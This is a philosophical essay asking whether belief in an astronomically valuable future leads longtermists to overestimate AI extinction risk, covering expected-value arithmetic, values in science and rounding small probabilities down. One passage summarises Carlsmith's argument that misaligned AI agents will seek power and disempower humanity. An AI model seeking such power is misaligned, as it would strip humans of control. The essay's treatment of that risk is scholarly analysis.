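# Do Longtermist Stakes Inflate Estimates of AI Extinction Risk?

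## The argument from astronomical stakes and the charge against it

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Its defenders point out that future people could vastly outnumber people alive today, and conclude that protecting that future deserves far more effort than it gets. Human extinction would end that future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that many longtermists, when pressed to name the dangers, rank artificial intelligence first among those facing us this century.

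Critics argue that people who think extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future will be reluctant to call its probability negligible, and so will overestimate the probability of extinction from AI. Critics mean different things by this charge, and whether it is fair depends on which they mean.

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The textbook way to discover someone's credence is to see what odds they would accept in a bet. This method fails for extinction because, as Bostrom's early paper *Existential risks* notes in a footnote, it would be foolish to bet on extinction when nobody could collect the winnings. The credences in this debate are therefore the numbers that people report. The stakes of a claim are how much would be lost or gained if it were true. Expected value combines probability and stakes by multiplying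 each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives.

Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), extends to any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. He lists three ways this could happen without extinction: humanity might stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. If AI systems held all the power and humans lived on without any say, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore always at least as high as that of extinction, and a person who puts existential catastrophe at 10% does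 not disagree with a person who puts extinction at 2%.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. They mean that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin about a hundred years after the decision. Comparing such benefits requires multiplying values by probabilities, so applying the thesis requires numerical estimates, and Bostrom had already published some very large ones.

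### Bostrom's calculation

An early form of the argument appears in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He counted the worthwhile lives that are never lived for each year that advanced technology and space settlement are delayed. He still recommended putting safety before speed, where safety means whatever most raises the probability that settlement happens at all.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom calculates the value of reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, starting with Earth alone. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then produce an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

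Then he lets in space settlement and minds that run on computers. This gives him 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He grants that the figure may be wrong and allows it only a 1% chance of being right. He also shrinks the cut in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The multiplication runs:

10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

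Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs yield ten billion times more. The discrepancy does not weaken his argument, because even if his stated answer were divided by another ten billion, the minute cut in risk would still be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

That insensitivity is what makes people uneasy. Nobody can cut a risk by more than its whole size, so the sum requires only that the probability of catastrophe be at least 10⁻²⁰, and practically any credence other than zero will do. (The minute number in the sum is the size of the cut. Bostrom does not think catastrophe itself anything like so improbable.)

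Greaves and MacAskill apply a more practical version of the argument to spending on AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century, and they estimate that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. Spending a hundred dollars would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. They compare this with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per hundred dollars, using three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The last column below is calculated from their figures and shows the credence in catastrophe at which AI safety spending would do no better than bednets, with their other assumptions unchanged.

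| Expected future lives | Worth of $100 on AI safety, at a credence of 0.1% | Credence at which bednets do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | a trillion lives | 1 in 40 quadrillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | a million lives | 1 in 40 billion |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 lives | 1 in 4 million |

On the main estimate, then, a person could lower the credence from one in a thousand to one in a quadrillion and still prefer AI safety to bednets. Small credences can also have a large effect on the estimated size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario in which one has any credence tends to determine the expected number of lives. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives, whatever one thinks of the smaller futures. They also sympathise with readers who dislike a case built on tiny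 credences in speculative scenarios, and they include the two lower estimates for those readers.

On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives to come, a credence of one in ten million would make bednets the better choice, so the result depends on the credence. Longtermists can therefore lose the argument by lowering a probability, but on the larger estimates they would have to lower it much further than most people would think to.

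### Four claims inside the charge

The argument from astronomical stakes works with almost any estimate of extinction risk, which raises the question of where the estimate came from. The complaint that the stakes inflate it covers at least four different answers.

1. The inflation claim: stakes raise the credence itself. A person who dwells on the loss of the future comes to think the loss more probable than the evidence warrants.
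2. The floor claim: stakes stop forecasters from going below some minimum, such as 1% or 0.1%, even when their evidence points lower.
3. The missing-argument claim: because a small number is enough for the conclusion, nobody takes the trouble to argue for the number.
4. The selection claim: people who already have high estimates join the community that worries about AI, so values and estimates go together without either having distorted the other.

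The inflation claim requires three premises about a forecaster: she believes the future could be vast, this belief raises her estimate of AI extinction risk, and her evidence does not justify the increase. Most people probably understand the charge this way, but it is surprisingly hard to find a critic who makes this claim explicitly.

Some critics come close to making this charge. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beth, a former believer, attributes most of that belief to "self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning", misleading language and anchoring on probability estimates that nobody had justified. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also suggests that motivated reasoning may play a part, mixed with a general foreboding about the future. The motive Beth describes is a wish to be important, which may well accompany a belief in astronomical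 stakes, since protecting 10⁵² lives would make a person very important. But Beth does not say that the size of the future raised the risk estimate.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken the reasoning behind AI safety to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They write that this idea has "taken a powerful hold" of the AI safety community, and they say it drives some people's conviction that AI risk should be society's top priority. This is a complaint about what people do with a probability once they have it. They also think the probabilities are inflated, but they give other reasons for that, so anyone who cites the Pascal passage for the inflation claim has misread them.

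The sentence that most suggests inflation comes from Bostrom, a proponent of the stakes argument. Early in his 2013 paper, he reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have looked into it, and he concedes that these rely heavily on subjective judgment. He then says that perhaps the strongest reason for judging the risk significant is "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". Read literally, this recommends letting the stakes raise the estimate. But his next sentence, that even a small probability could be highly significant in practice, suggests that "significant" means "worth acting on", which does depend on the stakes. A page later he treats the seriousness of a risk as depending on how many people it affects, how badly, and how probably, which also fits this more charitable reading. Still, the sentence directly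 follows a discussion of percentages, and a hasty reader could conclude that the size of the loss had supported the 10 to 20 per cent. "Risk" can mean either a probability or a probability weighted by harm, and someone who confused the two would not notice the mistake.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence on how the two sides differ. The study used several large language models together to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The corpus held 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Disagreements between opposing chains were mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction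 as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

This is evidence against a crude version of the inflation claim, on which pessimists are simply people who mind extinction more. It does not rule out a subtler version, on which the stakes would inflate credences by making a gloomy forecast or causal story look more plausible than it is. Koçak and colleagues warn that what a speaker says in public may not match the private reasoning behind the opinion. The two men's agreement that extinction is unacceptable also leaves open whether one is thinking of eight billion deaths and the other of 10⁵² lives that never happen.

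Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave two groups the same facts about a hazard, told only one of them that a vast future depends on it, and compared their probability estimates. A rougher test is to compare longtermists' existing estimates across causes of extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone would eliminate the same future as an AI that killed everyone, so if the size of the future inflates probability estimates, longtermists' estimates should be high for extinction from every cause, not only AI.

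The floor claim is narrower. It concerns only forecasters whose evidence would take them below the minimum, not someone who honestly arrives at 20%. Floors are easy to find in longtermist writing. Greaves and MacAskill think that anyone estimating the risk of catastrophe from AI, however cautiously, should put it at 0.1% or more. They also call it overconfident to be nearly certain that space settlement or digital minds will never come. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contains a similar remark from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Beckstead's remark rules out both extremes and concerns survival in general, so it poorly supports the charge that longtermists reject only reassuring estimates.

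None of these remarks rests on what would be lost. Greaves and MacAskill base their 0.1% on expert surveys and the arguments about AI they have just set out, and their point about space settlement and digital minds on the lack of any known scientific obstacle. Beckstead appeals to how uncertain the whole matter is. Someone could give reasons like these about a question of no importance. The floor claim needs the further premise that the stakes keep the estimates from going lower. The one critic here who describes the habit plainly is a commenter on From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, who was persuaded that it is at least reasonable to reject "a reluctance to assign very low probabilities" but does not blame the reluctance on the value of the future. To show that the stakes were to blame, a critic would need to find the same forecasters readily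 giving odds of one in a million on questions where they know just as little and not much depends on the answer. A cluster of reported estimates at some round number would suggest a floor but not show its cause. Track records will not help much either, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor show, the standard ways of scoring forecasts barely penalise such a floor.

Critics make the missing-argument claim much more explicitly. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that the probabilities in Bostrom-style calculations are "literally just made up", in a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* quotes and disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe "feelings dressed up as numbers". Thorstad asks for an argument as strong as the public alarm it is supposed to justify. All of these objections concern missing or inadequate support, and none depends on anyone's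 judgment being distorted.

The claim adds an explanation to this complaint, which is that longtermists leave the number unsupported because their conclusion would hold even if it were much smaller. The chapter by Greaves and MacAskill on AI shows how that could happen. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, cite expert judgments that put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 to 10%, and settle on 0.1% as a cautious lower bound. They then estimate that a billion dollars would avert 1% of the risk, and give no source or derivation alongside. On their main estimate of the future's size, they could have divided either figure by a million and reached the same conclusion, so they had little reason to refine it. They anticipate the objection and put it quite harshly, saying that perhaps the whole argument is little more than an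 assertion that their own subjective probabilities happen to support it. They answer that a credence can be reasonable without a watertight argument behind it, and that the credences needed to defeat their case are unreasonable. One such set combines only 10¹⁴ expected lives, a 0.001% probability of AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that risk. They add that the point is contentious and call for more research on these quantities.

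The claim that "nobody argues for the number" is false if taken literally. Thorstad sets out a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which uses six premises to conclude that there will be a catastrophe by 2070. The premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that agents with the right aims will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to deploy; that some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over humans; that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity; and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. In Carlsmith's version each premise is conditional on those before it, so a reader can assign a probability to each one and multiply them. Thorstad finds the support for the power-seeking premise too weak,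 but he accepts that Carlsmith offers some. The podcast study also suggests that pessimists argue for their conclusions. Across all its topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length.

A modest version of the claim is still defensible. Six premises can make a danger look real while leaving the probability of each step to judgment, and a reader may find very little support for giving a step 40% rather than 4%. To establish that astronomical stakes explain this lack of support, a critic would have to show that people who rely on those stakes argue less carefully for their numbers than people who argue for AI safety for the sake of those now living. For the second group, a drop from 5% to one in ten million could well end the discussion. A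 rival explanation is social. From the New World compares the relevant part of the blogosphere to improvised theatre, where performers must never say no, because a demand for evidence on those blogs tends to stop the conversation.

The selection claim has the widest support and is the least insulting. It holds that people form their estimates before they join a field, and that those with high estimates are more likely to join. Bostrom noted in *The future of humanity* (2009) that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, though he still found the agreement among researchers unsettling. Greaves and MacAskill expect a selection effect in surveys of people who work on existential risk, but little or none in surveys of AI researchers. They cite one survey of each kind, and both had a median of 5%, which would be mildly reassuring if the AI researchers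 were unselected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are selected too, because a belief that AI can change the world is, in their view, one of the main reasons for becoming an AI researcher, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may rationally think it dangerous. They suspect a similar effect in the forecasting community, since people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They mention that there are also reasons for underestimation, but set them aside on the ground that those who want restrictive policies bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but judging which way the estimates err requires considering those reasons too.

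Two other claims resemble the selection claim but are more damaging. The first is about selection in which arguments people discover and pass on, which Nuño Sempere mentions on the forum The Motte when explaining why estimates such as 80% doom by 2070 make him uneasy. If the people who look hardest for routes to catastrophe already expect one, a fair-minded newcomer will meet more arguments for doom than against it and end up with a credence that is too high. The second is about what happens after people join. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an echo chamber in which a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. Both effects distort individual credences, but the value of the future need not be the cause of either.

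Researchers could try to separate selection from distortion by asking people for their estimates before they had any contact with the community and again years later. If only selection were at work, the estimates of those who joined would start high and stay there. A rise after joining would suggest either distortion or good arguments that newcomers had not heard before, and researchers could not tell which from the two estimates alone.

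### How the claims come apart

A critic who establishes one of the four claims has not established any of the others. For example, selection can occur without inflation. Suppose that a thousand people think about AI for an afternoon, without considering the far future, and that 100 of them put the chance of extinction at 10% and 900 put it at 0.1%. Half of the first group and one in a hundred of the second then join a society for preventing AI catastrophe, which gives it 59 members. Their average estimate is about 8.5%, against about 1.1% for the original thousand. If the members then all read Bostrom and became longtermists, an outside survey would find a strong link between longtermism and high estimates, even though nobody had changed their estimate.

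A floor can also exist without inflation. A forecaster who refuses to go below 1% will overstate a risk that her evidence puts at one in ten thousand, but she can still report a 15% risk accurately. Inflation can also occur when no argument is missing, which may be more worrying. Someone might write two hundred careful pages and, because of the stakes, estimate slightly too high at every step.

The missing-argument claim can be true of an estimate that is exactly right. A philosopher who needs only some number above one in a million might write down 5% without defending it. If a long and competent inquiry later arrives at 5%, she was more confident than she was entitled to be, but her number was not too high. The inflation claim gives more reason to think an estimate is too high, but it doesn't establish that either. If the thought of 10⁵² lost lives moves a forecaster from 1% to 2% when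 her evidence supports 4%, the stakes have distorted her estimate, but it is still too low.

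## The reply that stakes bear on action and not on belief

Longtermists accused of letting the stakes inflate their estimates usually reply that stakes affect what people should do but not how likely anything is. Their premises are that a person should change a credence only on learning something that bears on whether the claim is true, and that the badness of an outcome is no evidence that it will happen. An asteroid is no more likely to hit a city because more people live there. It follows that the stakes should not change the credence, though they may change how high it has to be before one acts.

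The premise about badness needs the words "in itself", because the badness of an outcome can be indirect evidence about whether it will happen. People try to prevent disasters, so badness can be evidence that somebody will stop the outcome. Badness can also attract people who want to do harm, which is why terrorists choose crowded places. These are claims about how people behave, and a forecaster who relies on one has to argue for it as she would for any other claim. Some philosophers also argue that very large stakes should lower a credence for other reasons.

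### The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile

Take a precaution that costs c and would fully prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, one pays c for certain. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L

Suppose the credence p is 0.0005 and the precaution's cost c is 1. If the loss L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.001 and the expected loss is only 0.5, so the precaution is not worth taking. If L is 1,000,000, the threshold drops to 0.000001 and the expected loss is 500, so the precaution is worth taking, although the credence is still 0.0005. If the precaution removed only 1% of this larger risk, the threshold would be a hundred times higher, at 0.0001, and the precaution would still be worth taking. The credences at which bednets do as well as AI safety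 spending, calculated earlier from Greaves and MacAskill's figures, are thresholds of this kind, with the lives that bednets would have saved in place of c.

Critics who make this charge start by observing that longtermists are reluctant to call the probability of extinction negligible. But "negligible" means small enough to ignore, and that threshold depends on c/L. Suppose a longtermist and a critic both put extinction from AI at 0.0005. The longtermist, who thinks the loss would be enormous, is right to refuse the word, and the critic, who thinks it would be smaller, may be right to use it. Reluctance to say "negligible" is therefore very poor evidence that anyone's estimate is too high.

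### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science debated the same distinction in the 1950s, when they asked whether scientists can do their work without making ethical judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they must decide whether its probability is high enough to accept it. The required probability depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want great confidence before we accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but need less to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

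In an example close to the present subject, Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before detonating the first atomic bomb, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. He also wondered why they had settled for that value and not a higher one, and whether anybody had consciously asked the question in that form. The stakes affect how much assurance the scientists should have wanted, but not how probable the chain reaction was, so a critic cannot use the example to show that high stakes produce high estimates.

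Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine from which a tested sample has proved free of active virus, which gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. That probability may be high enough for a veterinarian who wants to inoculate monkeys but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate children. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, one of them is badly served. Always applying the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist gives both of them the probability instead, each can decide for himself.

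Readers of AI extinction forecasts differ at least as much as these two. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.0005 but he reports 0.002 to be on the safe side. A longtermist reader with 1,000,000 at stake would have taken the precaution anyway. A reader with 1,000 at stake has a threshold of 0.001, so the padded figure leads her to take a precaution that the forecaster's actual credence doesn't justify. She can't correct for padding she hasn't been told about. Anyone who multiplies the padded figure by the size of the loss also counts the stakes twice.

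Jeffrey grouped Pascal's wager with an argument in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates concedes that he is not sure knowledge can be had but urges people to inquire anyway. Jeffrey assigned numbers to this argument "for amusement": if knowledge is worth 1,000 and the effort saved by not inquiring is worth 1, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is as low as 0.001. He remarked that "faith" in these cases means commitment to a course of action and not intellectual assent to a thesis.

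Caution can nevertheless look like an inflated credence from outside. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for cases where nobody can assign prior probabilities, called minimax, which says to choose the option whose worst risk is smallest. He also showed that, under weak conditions, someone who follows this rule chooses as an expected-value maximiser would if she held the least favourable probabilities, given what she stands to lose. Jeffrey objected that such a rule presupposes a nature sensitive to human likes and dislikes, which nobody believes in a lucid moment. He then allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right, though he knew of no account of when. So if someone campaigns as though AI will probably kill everyone, a critic cannot tell from her conduct alone whether she has a high credence, a low credence and a very large L, or a policy of preparing for the worst.

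1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) introduces the view, held by some philosophers, that high stakes raise the standard a belief must meet to count as knowledge. Under that higher standard, someone may no longer count as knowing that AI is safe, but this does not by itself make them more confident that it is dangerous.

### Choosing a model, stopping and publishing

Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's answer. Whoever determines that the probability of a hypothesis is p, he wrote, has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. (He admitted to others, such as the fact that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no degree of confirmation to them.)

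Jeffrey's answer works for a credence that someone holds privately. A woman can be 70% confident of rain without ever deciding that the evidence suffices for the hypothesis "my confidence should be 70%". The answer works less well once she tells other people the number. Holding a probability, accepting a claim and reporting a probability are different things, and reporting is an act with consequences, as inoculating a child is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

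A forecaster also acts before she reports anything, since she has to choose a model. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) discuss the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Toxicologists have to interpret animal data with one of two models. In one, dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose; in the other, every dose adds some risk. How strict a test of statistical significance the toxicologists use affects which model the data appear to favour, and a mistake harms either industry or public health. A judgment about these harms can thus help determine whether toxicologists conclude that a small dose carries a small risk or none. Forecasters of AI extinction have far more room for choice. One may multiply probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, while another may start from the record of past technologies, none of which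 has wiped out humanity, and their initial estimates will differ widely.

She must also decide when to stop checking. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but each time she works through it she is equally likely to get 0.5% or 1.5%. If she gets 1.5%, she publishes it. If she gets 0.5%, she thinks of what is at stake, works through the evidence again and publishes the second result. Half of the time she publishes 1.5%, and the other half a second result that averages 1%. Her published figures therefore average 1.25%, a quarter too high, although she was honest on every pass. High stakes are a good reason to check twice, but she should do so whichever result she gets first, and average the two.

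The reply does not rule out inflating published estimates, because it allows stakes to influence actions, and reporting a number is an action. A forecaster might believe the risk is 0.2%, expect officials to ignore anything below 1%, and report 1% for the good of humanity. Her credence follows the evidence, so the reply gives no grounds for objecting to her report. One can still object that the report is dishonest, or, following Jeffrey, that her readers have stakes of their own. Critics who collect published estimates would be right to count hers as inflated, even though her belief is not.

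Philosophers disagree about how much room these choices leave for values. Parker (2014), in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, raises two objections to Eric Winsberg's claim that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities scientists derive from climate models. She grants that the objections do not wholly defeat the claim, but each suggests that he exaggerates the influence. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends Jeffrey's ideal under two conditions: choices of method must add little uncertainty about the stated uncertainty, and neither scientists nor decision-makers should be likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. It concludes that climate science is not a favourable setting for the ideal. AI extinction looks much worse on both counts, because climate modellers can at least compare their models with past weather, and an extinction probability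 is easy to repeat without the reasoning behind it.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç, by contrast, argue that letting social values set the standard of evidence invites wishful thinking and makes agreement harder, because people have no shared way to settle disputes about values. I would give the most weight to the worry about agreement if forecasts are meant to inform people who reject longtermism.

If a longtermist and a critic each let their values set their estimate of AI extinction risk, they would have no common estimate to argue about.

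### Economists who ask what risk is tolerable

Some economists keep probability and stakes apart in just the way the reply recommends. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, decline to predict the probability of AI doom. They ask instead how high it could be before a benevolent planner, acting for humanity as a whole, would rather do without AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their simplest case, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow much faster for ever. Call welfare without the takeover W₀ and welfare under a well-behaved AI W₁, and count extinction as zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest tolerable probability is

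p = (W₁ − W₀)/W₁

This is c/L again, where the cost c is the growth that humanity forgoes by taking the precaution, and the loss L that the precaution prevents is the whole good future. The table gives their results for growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it. The discount rate measures how much less the planner cares about later welfare, and a higher coefficient of risk aversion means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer.

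| Risk aversion | Discount rate 0.2% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.08% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

At a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable risk falls from 45% to 0.001% as risk aversion rises, even though forecasts about AI stay the same. The fall is steep because a coefficient of risk aversion above 1 limits the welfare that consumption can produce, so even enormous growth adds little to set against extinction. Caring more about the future can also make the planner accept more risk. With a coefficient of 1, the most patient planner accepts the greatest risk, because she also gives the most weight to centuries of growth. Growiec and Prettner state this as a general result, but in their baseline the most patient planner accepts the least risk.

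The economist Charles Jones takes a similar approach. In a set of slides (Jones 2025), he finds that a planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone, while one with a coefficient of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even the planner with a coefficient of 3 would accept a 25% chance. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

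None of this yields a probability of doom. Growiec and Prettner compare their thresholds with what they call guesstimates, given in public by well-known people, and Jones relies on what many experts believe. This borrowing bears on the missing-argument claim, which blames astronomical stakes for the lack of argument behind the numbers. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios even if future generations count for nothing, yet he still takes his probability from others. This is some evidence against the critics' explanation, but it is weak because economists routinely take the inputs to their models from other fields.

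### How far the reply reaches

The reply succeeds against the inflation claim as a matter of principle. If the thought of 10⁵² lives has raised a forecaster's credence, she has made a mistake by standards she probably accepts. But people may not follow the standards they accept. Most teachers agree that handwriting should not affect the mark for an argument, yet it may still affect the marks they give. Experiments are needed to find out whether the severity of an outcome shifts the probabilities people state.

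The reply does not refute the floor claim either. A forecaster could accept every step of the reply and still refuse to give an estimate below 1%, because she thinks lower numbers are overconfident or because she has never tried to defend one. The reply also does not address the selection claim, which is about who joins the community, not how its members reason.

The reply makes the missing-argument claim more plausible, because someone who follows it has little need to refine a credence that is already far above her threshold for acting. She would need to refine it if she had to choose between preventing extinction from AI and preventing it from a pandemic, because the loss would be the same in both cases and the choice would depend on the two probabilities and on what it would cost to reduce each.

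## Rounding small probabilities down to zero

If the loss L is large enough, the threshold c/L falls below any given nonzero credence, and an expected-value maximiser will act to prevent a catastrophe with a probability of one in a quadrillion. Many people feel that longtermists should round such a small probability down to zero. "Rounding down" can mean three things. A person can set her credence to zero, which means she takes extinction from AI to be impossible. She can keep a credence of one in a million but leave it out of her decisions. Or she can keep the credence and tell other people that the risk is negligible.

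Philosophers who recommend rounding down are talking about decisions. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes discounting very small probabilities to zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for donors comparing charitable causes, defends the practice but calls it foolish to lower the credence itself. Critics who call AI extinction negligible usually want people to stop basing policy on it, or to stop announcing it. Their opponents often answer as though the critics had claimed to be certain it won't happen. For example, the essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* compares zero and one to infinity, which can't be reached by counting. That is a good answer to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, but few critics think so.

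### A credence of zero

Bayes's rule describes how evidence should change a credence. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone's credence in extinction from AI is 10⁻⁶, and she then learns something 10,000 times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Her odds rise from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, or a credence of about 1%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise her credence to about 99%. If she had started at zero, her credence would still be zero, because multiplying zero odds by 10,000 leaves them at zero.

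Almost nobody has a credence of zero in this strict sense. If a critic says there is "zero chance" but would change his mind if an AI system seized a country's power grid, he had a small positive credence all along.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) argues that it is ad hoc to assign certain troublesome gambles a probability of zero in order to save expected utility theory from a paradox. She thinks a credence should respond to evidence, not to how inconvenient the credence is, though she notes that some philosophers disagree. By the same reasoning, a critic who lowers his credence because a higher one would oblige us to spend too much is making the mistake he attributes to longtermists.

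### Thresholds for decisions

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested neglecting small probabilities in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8). There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected value is infinite, even though three players in four win $4 or less. Ignoring outcomes below some probability makes the expected value finite. Rethink Priorities reports that with a cut-off of 10⁻³⁰, the game is worth $99.

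Later writers proposed specific thresholds, and Kosonen gives their reasons. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet, the philosopher and mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. According to Rethink Priorities, he worked backwards from the $50 he would be willing to pay to play the St Petersburg game. The game is worth $50 to a player who counts only its first fifty possible lengths. Monton allows other people to choose different thresholds, within reason.

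Buffon's reason is weaker than it looks, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.6% a year. Men of 56 who ignore the chance of dying tomorrow still write wills and buy life insurance.

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that every practical norm has some tolerance, just as a building plan may accept a board two millimetres wider or narrower than specified. Since decision theory is a practical norm too, he concludes that every decision has some probability, greater than zero, below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. He does not say what that probability is. Rethink Priorities worries that this argument assumes what it should prove. A builder can explain why two millimetres do no harm, perhaps because the same screws will hold the board, and Smith needs a comparable explanation for ignoring small chances of disaster. His conclusion also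 only permits people to ignore tiny probabilities, so a longtermist who keeps counting them is not irrational by his standard.

### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Almost any risk can be divided into smaller ones, which may each fall below the threshold. Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is 1%, made up of 200 different scenarios with a probability of 0.005% each. Every scenario is below Buffon's threshold of 0.01%, so someone who considers them one at a time ignores the entire risk. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists this dependence on how the possibilities are divided as one drawback of ignoring improbable ones.

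Dividing a risk by time can also bring it below a threshold. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction over a century, spread evenly, then the chance on any one day is about 3 in a million. This is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's, and both men had daily risks in mind. A planner who applied Buffon's threshold separately to each day could ignore a hazard that had a 97% chance of killing everyone within the century.

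One repair Kosonen discusses is to treat equally good or bad outcomes as a single outcome. Two hundred routes to an equal loss then become one outcome with a probability of 1%. But the losses are unlikely to be exactly equal, since extinction in 2060 leaves people ten more years of life than extinction in 2050. A method she calls tail discounting works better. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, each with a total probability below the threshold. If extinction scenarios make up the worst 1% of outcomes, Buffon's threshold affects only the worst hundredth of them, and the method treats even those as a slightly less terrible extinction.

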